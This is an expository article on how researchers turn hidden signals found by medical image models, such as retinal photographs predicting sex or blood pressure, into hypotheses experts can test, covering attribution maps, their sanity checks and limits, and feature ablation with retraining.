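# Turning signals found by outcome-trained models into hypotheses experts can test

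## What outcome-trained models find, and what a testable account must say

An outcome-trained model is a machine-learning model trained on labels from later events or independent measurements, rather than from experts reading the same input. In medicine the input is usually an image or a trace, such as a photograph of the retina, a slide of tumour tissue or an electrocardiogram. The label might be a heart attack three years later, or a cuff blood pressure reading from the same day. Some of these models predict things that no specialist can read from the same picture, so the picture must contain information that specialists do not use. Researchers call that information the signal, whether or not anyone can say what it is. They are increasingly trying to turn such signals into claims that doctors could test by measurement and refute if wrong.

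### Labels from outside the image

The historical starting point is *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, a Google study by Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018). The team trained neural networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients, and the 2017 preprint describes the procedure. Each network is a long chain of arithmetic operations that turns the pixels of a photograph into a prediction. Its 22 million adjustable weights start at random values. Training compares the prediction with the patient's label, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next photograph. Nobody programs in any knowledge of arteries or the optic disc. Apart from the network's design, the labels determine which patterns in the pixels end up in the weights.

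The source of the labels therefore limits what a model can learn. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, explain this statistically: a model that minimises squared error approximates E[Y | X], the average label Y among all cases with input X. If Y is an ophthalmologist's grade, the best possible model returns the average grade that ophthalmologists would give, so it can't learn anything the whole profession overlooks. When Y is a cuff reading instead, the model returns the average blood pressure of people whose retinas look like this one. That average doesn't depend on expert knowledge, so the model is limited by the information in the photograph and, in practice, the number of patients.

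Specialists also lack the feedback that the network gets. An ophthalmologist may look at many thousands of retinas in a career and rarely learn which patients later had a stroke.

### What the retinal networks scored

Two scores recur in this literature. One, the AUC, applies to yes-or-no labels and is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Peng (2018), in *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision*, puts the study's result for heart attacks and similar events in these terms. Given one patient who had an event within five years and one who did not, the algorithm picked the right one 70% of the time. The 70% is the share of such pairs ranked correctly, not the share of high-scoring patients who go on to have an event, which is far lower where events are rare.

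R² applies to labels that are quantities, such as age. It is the share of the variance that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect model scores 1, a model that predicts the average value for everyone scores 0, and a model that does worse than that scores below 0.

Poplin and colleagues obtained these results on 12,026 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, whom they had kept out of training:

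| Label | Where the label came from | Score | Mean error, against guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Birth year on record | R² 0.74 | 3.26 years against 7.06 |
| Systolic blood pressure | Measurement | R² 0.36 | 11.35 mmHg against 14.57 |
| Body mass index | Measurement | R² 0.13 | 3.29 against 3.62 |
| Sex | Recorded field | AUC 0.97 | |
| Current smoking | Participant's own answer | AUC 0.71 | |
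| Major cardiovascular event within five years | Follow-up | AUC 0.70 | |

The last row of the table has the only true clinical outcome and the least impressive result. Age alone gave an AUC of 0.66 for the same events, with a confidence interval that overlaps the network's. SCORE, a standard European risk calculator, reached 0.72 with or without the network's prediction added. Only 105 patients in the comparison had an event. A network that can estimate age to within about three years will get much of its AUC from age, so the result is weak evidence that the retina holds any sign of a coming heart attack apart from age.

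Sex gave the strongest result, although it is a recorded fact about the patient rather than a clinical outcome. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) explains that UK Biobank took sex from a central registry at recruitment, that some participants later updated it, and that predicting it has no clinical use. It is useful for testing methods because nearly every medical dataset records it, the two groups are of similar size, and ophthalmologists cannot see it in the retina. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance before training. So if a method extracts a correct visual difference between male and female retinas, the experts cannot have supplied it. Recorded sex can also be checked independently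 against the person's genes, whereas an expert's opinion offers no such check. In one of Korot and colleagues' validation images, the recorded sex disagreed with the genes, and the network's prediction, counted as an error, matched them, though one image proves little.

### Why the score teaches experts nothing

An AUC of 0.97 shows that the photographs contain information about sex, but not where in the photograph that information lies or what it looks like. Reading the model's weights does not help either. Freiesleben and colleagues compare two models that predict Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades. The linear model has a coefficient of 0.77, which means that one more mark in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more in mathematics. A neural network with more inputs cut the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights can be interpreted this way. They note that in image networks, a single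 internal unit can respond to cats' heads, car bodies and bees.

A high score also does not show that the signal has anything to do with the body part in the picture, or with the label as a doctor would understand it. Two precautions guard against different mistakes here.

Testing a hypothesis requires held-out data, meaning cases that researchers used neither to train the model nor to form the hypothesis. A network with millions of weights can partly memorise its training cases, so its accuracy must be measured on other cases. Those cases must also come from different people. Korot and colleagues kept each participant's left, right and repeat photographs in the same subset, since a network could otherwise do well by recognising an eye it had seen in training. Researchers need new cases too, because someone who notices a pattern in a hundred photographs will tend to find it again in the same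 hundred. Data from another hospital are a harder test. The accuracy of the Korot model fell from 86.5% in UK Biobank to 78.6% at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Most of the loss came from eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of the retina, where accuracy was 69.4%, against 85.4% in the other eyes.

Held-out data give little protection against confounding. A confounder is a third factor linked to both the feature and the outcome, which can make them appear directly related, and it is usually present in the held-out cases too. In *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) trained networks on retinal photographs of 3,000 people in Qatar and predicted testosterone with an R² of 0.54. Their testosterone model had been predicting sex, which retinal photographs reveal, and men have far more testosterone than women.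 When the team trained separate networks for each sex, R² fell to 0.03 in women and 0.04 in men. A network trained on a random half of the mixed data still reached 0.48, so the smaller sample does not explain the drop.

By contrast, the network in the same study predicted blood pressure better than a regression on age and sex alone, with an R² of 0.44 in women and 0.19 in men. Age still accounted for part of the result, since R² was 0.40 across all participants but between 0.04 and 0.30 within age groups. So the retina contains some information about blood pressure that age and sex do not account for, and it is reasonable to look for an explanation of that signal.

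### Three claims about one blood vessel

Suppose someone explains a blood pressure model by pointing to narrow arterioles, the small arteries that carry blood through the retina. They could be claiming that the model responds to this feature (the model claim), that the feature is associated with the outcome in patients (the association claim), or that the feature reflects a particular process in the body (the process claim). *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separately defines functional, statistical and causal relevance, which closely match these three claims.

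**The model claim** concerns a computer program. In Raskutti and colleagues' terms, a prediction function depends on a feature if two inputs that differ only in that feature can get different predictions. Evidence for this comes from changing the input, which requires no new patients. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues trained a classifier to detect systolic pressure of 140 mmHg or more, then used an image generator to change one visual property of a retinal photograph at a time. One change raised the predicted chance of high pressure, and clinical experts described it as arteriolar narrowing. That description is the experts' interpretation, and the generator may have altered something else along with the vessels, but this is still decent evidence for the model claim. Gianmarco Mengaldo, an engineer quoted in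 National University of Singapore's *An explainable AI framework for scientific discovery and high-stakes applications* (2026), calls an explanation of this kind "only a lead".

**The association claim** is about patients, not the model. It is the claim that the feature F and the outcome Y share information, I(F; Y) > 0, so that knowing one improves a guess about the other. Testing it requires measuring arterioles in real photographs by a fixed rule and comparing their widths with blood pressure. Tapp, Owen and colleagues (2019) studied measured vessel widths in UK Biobank in *Associations of Retinal Microvascular Diameters and Tortuosity With Blood Pressure*. *Retinal vessel caliber and cognitive performance* reports that narrower arterioles went with higher pressure in that study. Gerrits and colleagues cite earlier work that linked narrower arterioles to a higher risk of developing hypertension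 over ten years. Because the association was already well supported before anyone trained the classifier, the arteriole result is a positive control, in which the method recovered a known answer, rather than a discovery.

**The process claim** is harder. Narrow arterioles may raise blood pressure by increasing resistance to flow, or high pressure may narrow the arterioles. Ageing, for example, may also narrow the arterioles and raise pressure. All three explanations predict the same association, so more photographs of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. In the notation of Raskutti and colleagues, the feature F causes the outcome Y if P(Y | do(F = a)) differs from P(Y | do(F = b)), where "do" means that someone sets F instead of observing it. If pressure narrows the vessels, F and Y swap places.

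Researchers cannot randomly assign people wide or narrow arterioles, so Mendelian randomisation uses gene variants as a stand-in for a randomised trial. People receive these variants at conception, and later illness cannot alter them. Li, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Causality between Blood Pressure and Retinal Vascular Caliber*, used a genetic score for blood pressure in 6,528 people in Singapore to isolate the effect of pressure on vessel width. *Genetic Loci for Retinal Arteriolar Microcirculation* provides evidence on the opposite direction. It searched for gene variants in 18,722 people and found one associated with arteriole width, a finding that held up in 3,939 others. If narrow arterioles raise blood pressure, carriers of the narrowing version should have more hypertension, but independent studies found no significant link. This result counts only slightly against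 the idea, because the studies had modest samples and a single variant may shift vessel width too little to matter.

Proving the model claim does not prove the others, because the functional definition does not refer to patients. Raskutti and colleagues prove that functional relevance coincides with a form of statistical relevance (association once all the other features are known) under strict conditions. For example, the outcome must follow from the features through the prediction function without noise, and the other features must not already determine the one in question. Medical images satisfy neither condition. The gap also appears in practice. In Lang and colleagues' model for predicting sex, one visible change moved the prediction in the direction opposite to what earlier research had found.

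Showing that an association is causal requires something like randomisation. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a post also titled *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe a model that predicts low haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in blood, from photographs of the outer eye. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin, so the model claim is true. The association claim is very probably true too, because women wear more make-up than men and tend to have lower haemoglobin. But the causal claim is false, because removing the eyeliner would not change anyone's haemoglobin.

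### The parts of a testable hypothesis

"The model uses the blood vessels" is too vague to be a hypothesis experts can test. Three ophthalmologists who inspected heat maps for Poplin and colleagues marked the vessels as highlighted in 98% of the maps for systolic pressure, 95% of those for age and 91% of those for smoking. Because the statement fits all three targets so well, an expert cannot learn from it what to look for in any of them.

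A testable version of the claim is that, among adults aged 40 to 69 without eye disease, people with systolic pressure of 140 mmHg or more have a smaller average arteriole width than people of the same age and sex with lower pressure. Width is measured from a retinal photograph using a fixed protocol. The hypothesis fails if a new sample, large enough to detect a difference of a size stated in advance, shows no such difference or the reverse.

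The measuring protocol, or operational definition, is a rule for measuring the feature that anyone can apply without the model. Without such a rule, only the model could detect the feature, and the test would be circular.

The direction of an effect matters because people can explain either direction once they have seen the result. In Lang and colleagues' study, a thicker corneal arcus, a pale ring that becomes more common with age, lowered the predicted chance of poor blood sugar control. The experts had expected the opposite. They suggested that the sickest older patients had left the screening programme that supplied the photographs. That may well be right, but people could have offered this sort of explanation for either result.

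The statement should name the population because associations vary between groups. The link between arteriole width and blood pressure is weaker in older people, perhaps because stiffer vessels narrow less, so a null result in eighty-year-olds would not refute a claim about fifty-year-olds. The statement should also specify the outcome, because blood pressure on the day of the photograph and hypertension ten years later are different outcomes.

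Of the parts of a testable account, researchers most often leave out the result that would refute it. An account is a post hoc story, however plausible, if no stated result would count against it, and Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) warn in *Explainable AI* that justifications after the fact can create a false sense of understanding. A hypothesis can also pass its test and still explain only a little of what the model does. A named feature's coverage, the share of the model's predictive power that it accounts for, therefore needs a separate measurement.

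### The order of work

Researchers usually start by locating the signal with attribution maps, which score each region of the image. They then remove or blur parts of the input and measure how much the model's performance drops. If location is not enough, they generate altered images to see which visible change moves the prediction, or sort image patches and the model's internal features into groups for specialists to inspect, as pathologists did with colon cancer. Next, they name the feature, define it operationally and check whether rival causes such as age, sex or the camera could explain it. They then test the hypothesis in new patients, and experts try to learn to recognize the feature themselves. Work on a possible electrocardiographic marker of sudden cardiac death applies these steps to a fatal outcome and a previously unknown sign.

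## Attribution maps: where the model looks

Attribution maps score each region of an image by its contribution to the model's output, and software usually shows the scores as colours over the image. A map needs only the trained model and one image, so it is an easy first step. Because methods define contribution differently, a red patch over the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, means something different under each method.

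### How the scores come about

The simplest method is the gradient map. Write S(x) for the model's score for one label, such as "male", on an image with pixel values x. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define the map as

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

The map shows how fast the score changes as each pixel changes while the others stay fixed. Training uses such rates to adjust the weights, and computes them with a backward calculation called backpropagation. Continuing that calculation back to the pixels produces the map. If a pixel is bright on the map, a tiny change to it would move the score.

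The gradient can miss a feature that matters a great deal. Suppose the score depends on one quantity x, say the redness of a patch, and rises one for one until x reaches 1, after which it stays flat. In an image where x is 2 the gradient is zero, although redness supplied the whole score. Integrated gradients deal with this problem, known as saturation, by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image x̄, often all black, to the real one:

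E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the score gained between baseline and image. A bright pixel on the map now marks a pixel that accounts for part of the difference between this image's score and the baseline's. The map also depends on which baseline the researcher chooses, because a pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of zero however the model uses it. A black baseline therefore understates the importance of dark features.

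Guided backpropagation alters the backward calculation itself. Most image networks contain units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Ordinary backpropagation sends a gradient back through such a unit only if the unit was active. The guided version also throws away every negative gradient it meets:

Rˡ = 1[Rˡ⁺¹ > 0] × 1[fˡ > 0] × Rˡ⁺¹

Here fˡ is the unit's activation, Rˡ⁺¹ is the gradient arriving from the layer above, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The maps are crisp and look convincing, but they are no longer gradients of the model's score. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that the maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly the same on a photograph of both animals.

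Their own method, Grad-CAM, works on an inner layer of the network. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids called feature maps, and each grid Aᵏ records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM first gives each grid a weight for the label c, by averaging the gradient of that label's score yᶜ over the grid's Z cells:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds the grids together in proportion to their weights and sets negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU:

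L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

A bright cell contains patterns that raise the score for this label. Selvaraju and colleagues drop cells with negative totals because they probably belong to other labels. For a two-way label such as sex, a map for "male" therefore leaves out whatever counted towards "female", so a researcher needs both maps. The map is also coarse, only a 14 × 14 grid in the networks they describe. Software stretches it smoothly over the full image, which makes it look more precise than it is.

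### A location leaves the feature open

Delavari and colleagues report that when Poplin and colleagues made maps for their model for predicting sex, 78% of the maps highlighted the optic disc and 71% highlighted the blood vessels. If these maps are accurate, men's discs might be larger, paler, more sharply edged or different in texture, or the vessels might leave the disc at a different angle. Each of these is a separate hypothesis with its own measurement, but all of them could produce the same bright disc on a map, because a map holds one number per location, which cannot encode colour, width and texture at once.

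A bright region doesn't show that anything there is abnormal. It also doesn't show that the model needs the region, since the same information may be available elsewhere in the image. Display software often rescales each map to its own maximum, so even a map of meaningless scores will have a bright spot somewhere.

One way to get from a location to a feature is to measure the tissue in the region the map highlights. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* (Singh, Brima and colleagues, 2025) did this with 3,253 brain scans and a network that separates Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and normal cognition. Software divided each brain into 100 anatomical regions. For each region, the team added up the map's scores, divided the total by the region's volume, and reported the result alongside the region's volume and cortical thickness. They expressed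 all three as deviations from the values expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and brain size. This adds to "the model uses this region" a finding that a radiologist can check, such as that the cortex there is thinner than expected. Even so, the model might be using some other property of the same tissue. The approach also relies on decades of dementia research showing that volume and thickness are worth measuring, and nobody has an equivalent list of measurements for an unknown sign.

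### Scrambling the model

Everything so far assumes that the map reflects the model. Adebayo and colleagues tested that assumption by altering the model and checking whether the map changed. They first replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps at each stage with the original. They then shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The network trained on shuffled labels was a negative control, a case with no real signal to find, because it had learned nothing that carried over to new images.

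Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same however many layers the team randomised, and they still marked plausible parts of the object when the network had learned random labels. With integrated gradients, the plus and minus signs of the scores became unrelated to the original almost at once. But the outline of the object, a bird in one example, remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised, so anyone judging by eye could have accepted the map as an explanation.

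The team found that some of these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which is software that marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model. This is a serious problem for retinal work because vessels and the rim of the optic disc are among the sharpest edges in a retinal photograph, so a method that mostly traces edges will highlight them for any label.

Passing the test is a minimum requirement, and a map that depends on the weights can still mislead. Test results also vary between settings. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, repeated the weight test on networks that detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or pneumonia in chest X-rays. They counted a pass when scrambling the network changed the map at least as much as maps of two different patients differ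 from each other.

| Method | Adebayo and colleagues, everyday images | Arun and colleagues, collapsed lung | Arun and colleagues, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Integrated gradients | Signs changed, outline stayed | Failed | Failed |
| Guided backpropagation | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed | Passed | Passed |

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend partly on the data, and guided backpropagation passes the paper's modified version. This reversal may come from the different pass mark, the different images or both. A published pass is therefore weak evidence about a new model on new images, and researchers should rerun the test on their own models and images.

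### Tests against findings that radiologists can outline

A localisation benchmark is a positive control. It uses a disease that radiologists can see and outline, and measures how well the attribution map's bright area matches the outline. Arun and colleagues treated each pixel's brightness as a guess about whether the pixel lay inside the outline, and scored the guesses by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. They used the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, unchanged from patient to patient, as a low bar, and networks trained directly on the outlines as a high bar.

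For collapsed lungs, XRAI, a region-based variant of integrated gradients, scored 0.224, the best of the eight map methods. The fixed average picture scored 0.142 and the purpose-built network 0.404. The other seven methods did no better than the average picture, and four did significantly worse. For pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.519, the average picture 0.465 and the purpose-built network 0.596. Although its maps were the best placed, XRAI failed the weight-scrambling test on both datasets, making it one of the methods least sensitive to what the network had learned.

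The same study trained a second network of identical design on the same collapsed-lung images and compared the two sets of maps on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The purpose-built localisation networks scored 0.976, XRAI scored 0.643, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.176. A researcher who trains one network and studies its maps may therefore be studying patterns that another training run would not reproduce. Perfect agreement isn't a fair requirement, though, because two networks might rely on different evidence.

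*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists at locating disease. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complex shapes. Any unknown sign in the retina may well be small too, since specialists have overlooked it.

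Arun and colleagues recommend training a network on outlines whenever the goal is to locate something. That isn't possible for an unknown signal, because nobody can draw the outlines. Benchmarks that compare maps with outlines also can't distinguish a faulty map from a network that relies on something outside the outline. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) reports on networks trained to tell apart three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. For pituitary tumours the networks were right more than 94% of the time, yet the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in only 7% of cases. Grad-CAM may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the networks relied on other parts of the image. Earlier research had found that tumour type in this dataset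 can be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice.

The team also tried training the network to keep its maps consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The brightest point then fell inside the tumour in 36% of all cases, up from 27%. To check whether the network now depended more on the highlighted areas, they removed or restored those areas and measured how the prediction changed. One measure improved from 0.73 to 0.78, another worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and the third stayed at 0.57. So the training made the maps look more like a radiologist's outline, but there was no clear evidence that they showed more accurately what the model relied on.

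Checks that remove the highlighted areas can give different results depending on what replaces them. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven map methods on a breast MRI classifier in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. When they blacked out patches in order of importance, the methods that make a separate map for each diagnosis scored between 0.346 and 0.358, about the same as a random order, which scored 0.355 (lower is better). When they instead made the network leave the patches out of its calculation, random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, both scored 0.336. They think the black patches, which were darker than anything in a real scan, disrupted the network regardless of what they covered. Their classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models, but Grad-CAM was among the best two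 under every replacement they tried. A map's appearance was again a poor guide to its score, since most of the methods marked the lesion in malignant cases but their scores still differed widely.

### What mathematics rules out

Better software will not remove all of these problems. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit for every method with two properties. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline μ:

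Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ

When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, have both properties.

Now suppose a user wants to know whether the output responds to feature j near the image x, and has only the attribution to go on. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

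specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule for reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing. The redness example shows why. Completeness gave redness a score of 1 because the output had risen by 1 from the baseline, but at x = 2 a small change in redness has no effect. Another model could have the same attribution and respond steeply at x = 2. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model has both, because changing a model far from x can produce the chosen attribution without altering the model's behaviour near x.

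The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around x, that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image normally does, and that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition. The theorem does not cover linear models, which most methods describe correctly, or the plain gradient, which is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation are not complete, so the theorem does not show whether they are reliable.

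The theorem is also a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on networks trained on real data. The team therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions showed which way a feature pushed the output and whether the output was sensitive to it. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient and two related methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but all the methods were comparable to guessing on images. The image tests were harsher than medical use because they concerned single pixels, whereas a doctor asks about whole structures. The theorem, however, extends to groups of features.

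*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a second theorem relevant to the disagreement between retrained networks. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete. The proof assumes only that equally good models can rank the features differently. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as are the widths of vessels in one eye, so researchers should expect some instability from any method that ranks them.

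As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing the input and rerunning the model many times. They calculate that, for ten pixels and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful response more than 90% of the time with no false alarms.

### Networks that score patches separately

Another option is to build a network whose map needs no approximation. BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, cuts an image into small overlapping patches and gives each patch p its own score s(p) for a label, without access to the rest of the image. The output is the average:

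S(x) = (1/N) Σₚ s(p)

The patch scores form the attribution map. Changing one spot affects only the scores of the patches that contain it, so a patch's brightness shows exactly how much it raised the average. Small patches also narrow down what the feature could be, because a specialist can compare the highest-scoring patches from many patients and look for what they share.

Delavari and colleagues describe a BagNet trained to predict sex from the retina. Most of the evidence for "male" came from the optic disc and most of the evidence for "female" from the macula, the central area of the retina, but the model's developers said they did not yet know what specifically differed within those areas. So even an exact map can locate the evidence without identifying the feature. *MedicalPatchNet* applies the patch design to chest X-rays, using 223,414 training images, and compares its maps and Grad-CAM's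 with radiologists' outlines. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) aims to produce patch-level maps in a newer type of network, and its maps changed greatly when the weights were randomised.

A network that scores patches in isolation can't use the total length of the vessels or the distance between disc and macula, because no single patch contains them. If the signal depends on such features, a patch network will be less accurate than an ordinary one, so a drop in accuracy is a clue that the signal extends beyond single patches. The patch scores also explain only that network's predictions, and an ordinary network trained on the same photographs may use a different signal.

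### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Delavari and colleagues accept most of this criticism but still use maps as inspiration. They drew 14 hypotheses about sex differences from the maps to test on new photographs. This defence is sound within limits, because a fair test on independent data will reject a bad hypothesis wherever it came from.

However, a successful test supports the association claim but not the model claim, since the network may have used something else. And a map that mostly traces edges adds little, because hypotheses drawn from it come from the photograph and the viewer's expectations. Delavari and colleagues mention a study by Yamashita and colleagues, who chose about 40 retinal measurements from clinical knowledge and also found sex differences around the disc and in the vessels. They didn't correct for running so many tests, so some of their findings may be due to chance.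 Still, the overlap makes it hard to know how much the maps contributed.

### Choosing and viewing maps

Grad-CAM is the most defensible first choice for an ordinary image network. It passed the scrambling tests in both studies and did comparatively well on chest X-rays and breast MRI. Guided backpropagation is a poor choice for finding an unknown sign, because its sharp detail may come from the input image alone. Grad-CAM's grid size limits how precisely its map can locate a sign. In *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT*, the grid had 4 × 4 cells, each stretched to cover 28 × 28 pixels, so the map couldn't distinguish one small vessel from its neighbour.

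In that study, the scans had already been cropped to the heart, which partly accounted for the bright centres of the maps. To avoid reading too much into this brightness, the researchers compared each map with a random map of the same coarseness and with a plain blob in the middle of the image. Maps of retinal photographs need similar comparisons, since the disc and main vessels sit in much the same place in every picture. Training the network several times from different starting weights is a further check, because a region that is bright in the maps from only one of five equally accurate networks is a poor basis for a hypothesis.

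No study here establishes how many cases to view, but simple statistics give a lower limit. A researcher needs 59 randomly chosen cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a pattern that occurs in 5% of patients. Estimating how often the maps highlight a region also takes many cases. When the true figure is near half, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 cases and about 10 with 100. The cases should be drawn at random, with the model's errors included, because hand-picked examples tend to be the ones that already look convincing.

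Researchers also need to control for the viewers' expectations. They can mix in maps from a network trained on shuffled labels, without telling the ophthalmologists which are which. If the ophthalmologists marked the optic disc as highlighted in about 78% of those maps too, the figure for the real model would not be evidence of a link between the disc and sex.

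## Feature ablation: what the model can do without

Feature ablation removes or degrades part of the input and measures how much predictive performance the model loses. It is a natural check on an attribution map. If the map is bright over the optic disc, researchers can cover the disc in every photograph and see whether the model still predicts the outcome.

Researchers have to decide what to remove, which can be a region, colour, fine detail or a whole input channel, as when they train an electrocardiogram model on one of the usual twelve leads. They also have to decide how to remove it. Covering a region with black or an average colour deletes it, cropping deletes everything around it, and blurring or filtering keeps the layout but removes detail of a chosen size. Finally, they have to decide whether to test the original model on the altered images or train a new one on them, and this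 decision changes the meaning of the result more than the other two do.

### With and without retraining

A network trained on images of whole retinas may predict badly when a black circle covers the disc, either because the disc is hidden or because the image is unlike anything in its training data. We can't tell which from the score alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of unfamiliar images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of a large set of everyday photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So more than four-fifths of the fall came from the unfamiliar look of the images, and the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of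 the information.

In Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain procedure (ROAR), researchers alter every training and test image in the same way and train a new network from random starting weights. They repeat this several times (five in the original study) and compare the average score with that of networks trained on intact images. If m(x) is the altered image, f the original network and g a network trained on altered images, then a test without retraining scores f(m(x)), while ROAR scores g(m(x)).

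The original network f does not appear in g(m(x)). ROAR therefore measures what information remains in the altered images, not what the original network uses. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly treats ROAR as an indicator of the key features of a dataset rather than of one particular model.

A model can depend on features that carry no information about the label, as an artificial dataset in Hooker and colleagues' study shows. Each case has 16 features, and only four are informative. All 16 also contain some of the same random noise, so a linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to cancel the noise in the other four. When the team removed the uninformative features without retraining the model, accuracy soon began to fall. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone, because the remaining four were enough. Hooker and colleagues treat the early fall as misleading.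 It is misleading about which features carry information about the label, but it correctly shows that the original model depended on the 12 uninformative ones.

In the arteriole example, covering the vessels and testing the original model bears on the model claim. Retraining on the covered photographs bears on the association claim, because it shows whether the rest of the photograph predicts blood pressure equally well. Someone looking for a new sign in patients will usually learn more from retraining.

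ROAR can also rank attribution maps, since removing the pixels that a good map scores highest should reduce accuracy the most. By this test, gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version prepared for a 2026 workshop, reports that the ranking has a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are.

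### Two regions with the same information

Small drops in AUC are hard to interpret because different parts of an image can carry the same information. The table below illustrates this with invented AUCs of retrained networks for two regions, A and B, in three imaginary datasets.

| Images used for training and testing | A and B carry the same information | Neither carries any | Only the combination of A and B is informative |
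|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A removed | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| B removed | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| A and B removed | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Only A kept | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Only B kept | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

A researcher who removed one region at a time would lose at most 0.01 in either of the first two datasets, and might conclude that neither region matters. Removing both regions together exposes the difference. If L is the loss in AUC, the quantity to look at is

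L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B)

In the dataset with duplicate information, this value is 0.28 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.26. A clearly positive value means that each region can substitute for the other. When only the combination of regions is informative, for example when the sign is a difference in colour between them, the value is 0.29 − 0.28 − 0.28 = −0.27.

Keeping one region and removing everything else is another way to find duplicates. In the first dataset, each region alone scores 0.79 and the whole image scores only 0.80, so the regions must largely repeat each other. This check becomes useful as the number of regions grows. With nine regions, a signal with three copies would survive the removal of any of the 36 pairs, but nine experiments that each keep a single region would find all three copies.

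Testing the original network shows which features that particular network uses, which retraining cannot show. Suppose the network for the first dataset learned only from A. Covering A would lower its performance to about 0.52, and covering B would change nothing, although B is just as informative. Another training run might have produced a network that used B instead, which is one reason maps from retrained networks can disagree.

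### What a drop in AUC supports

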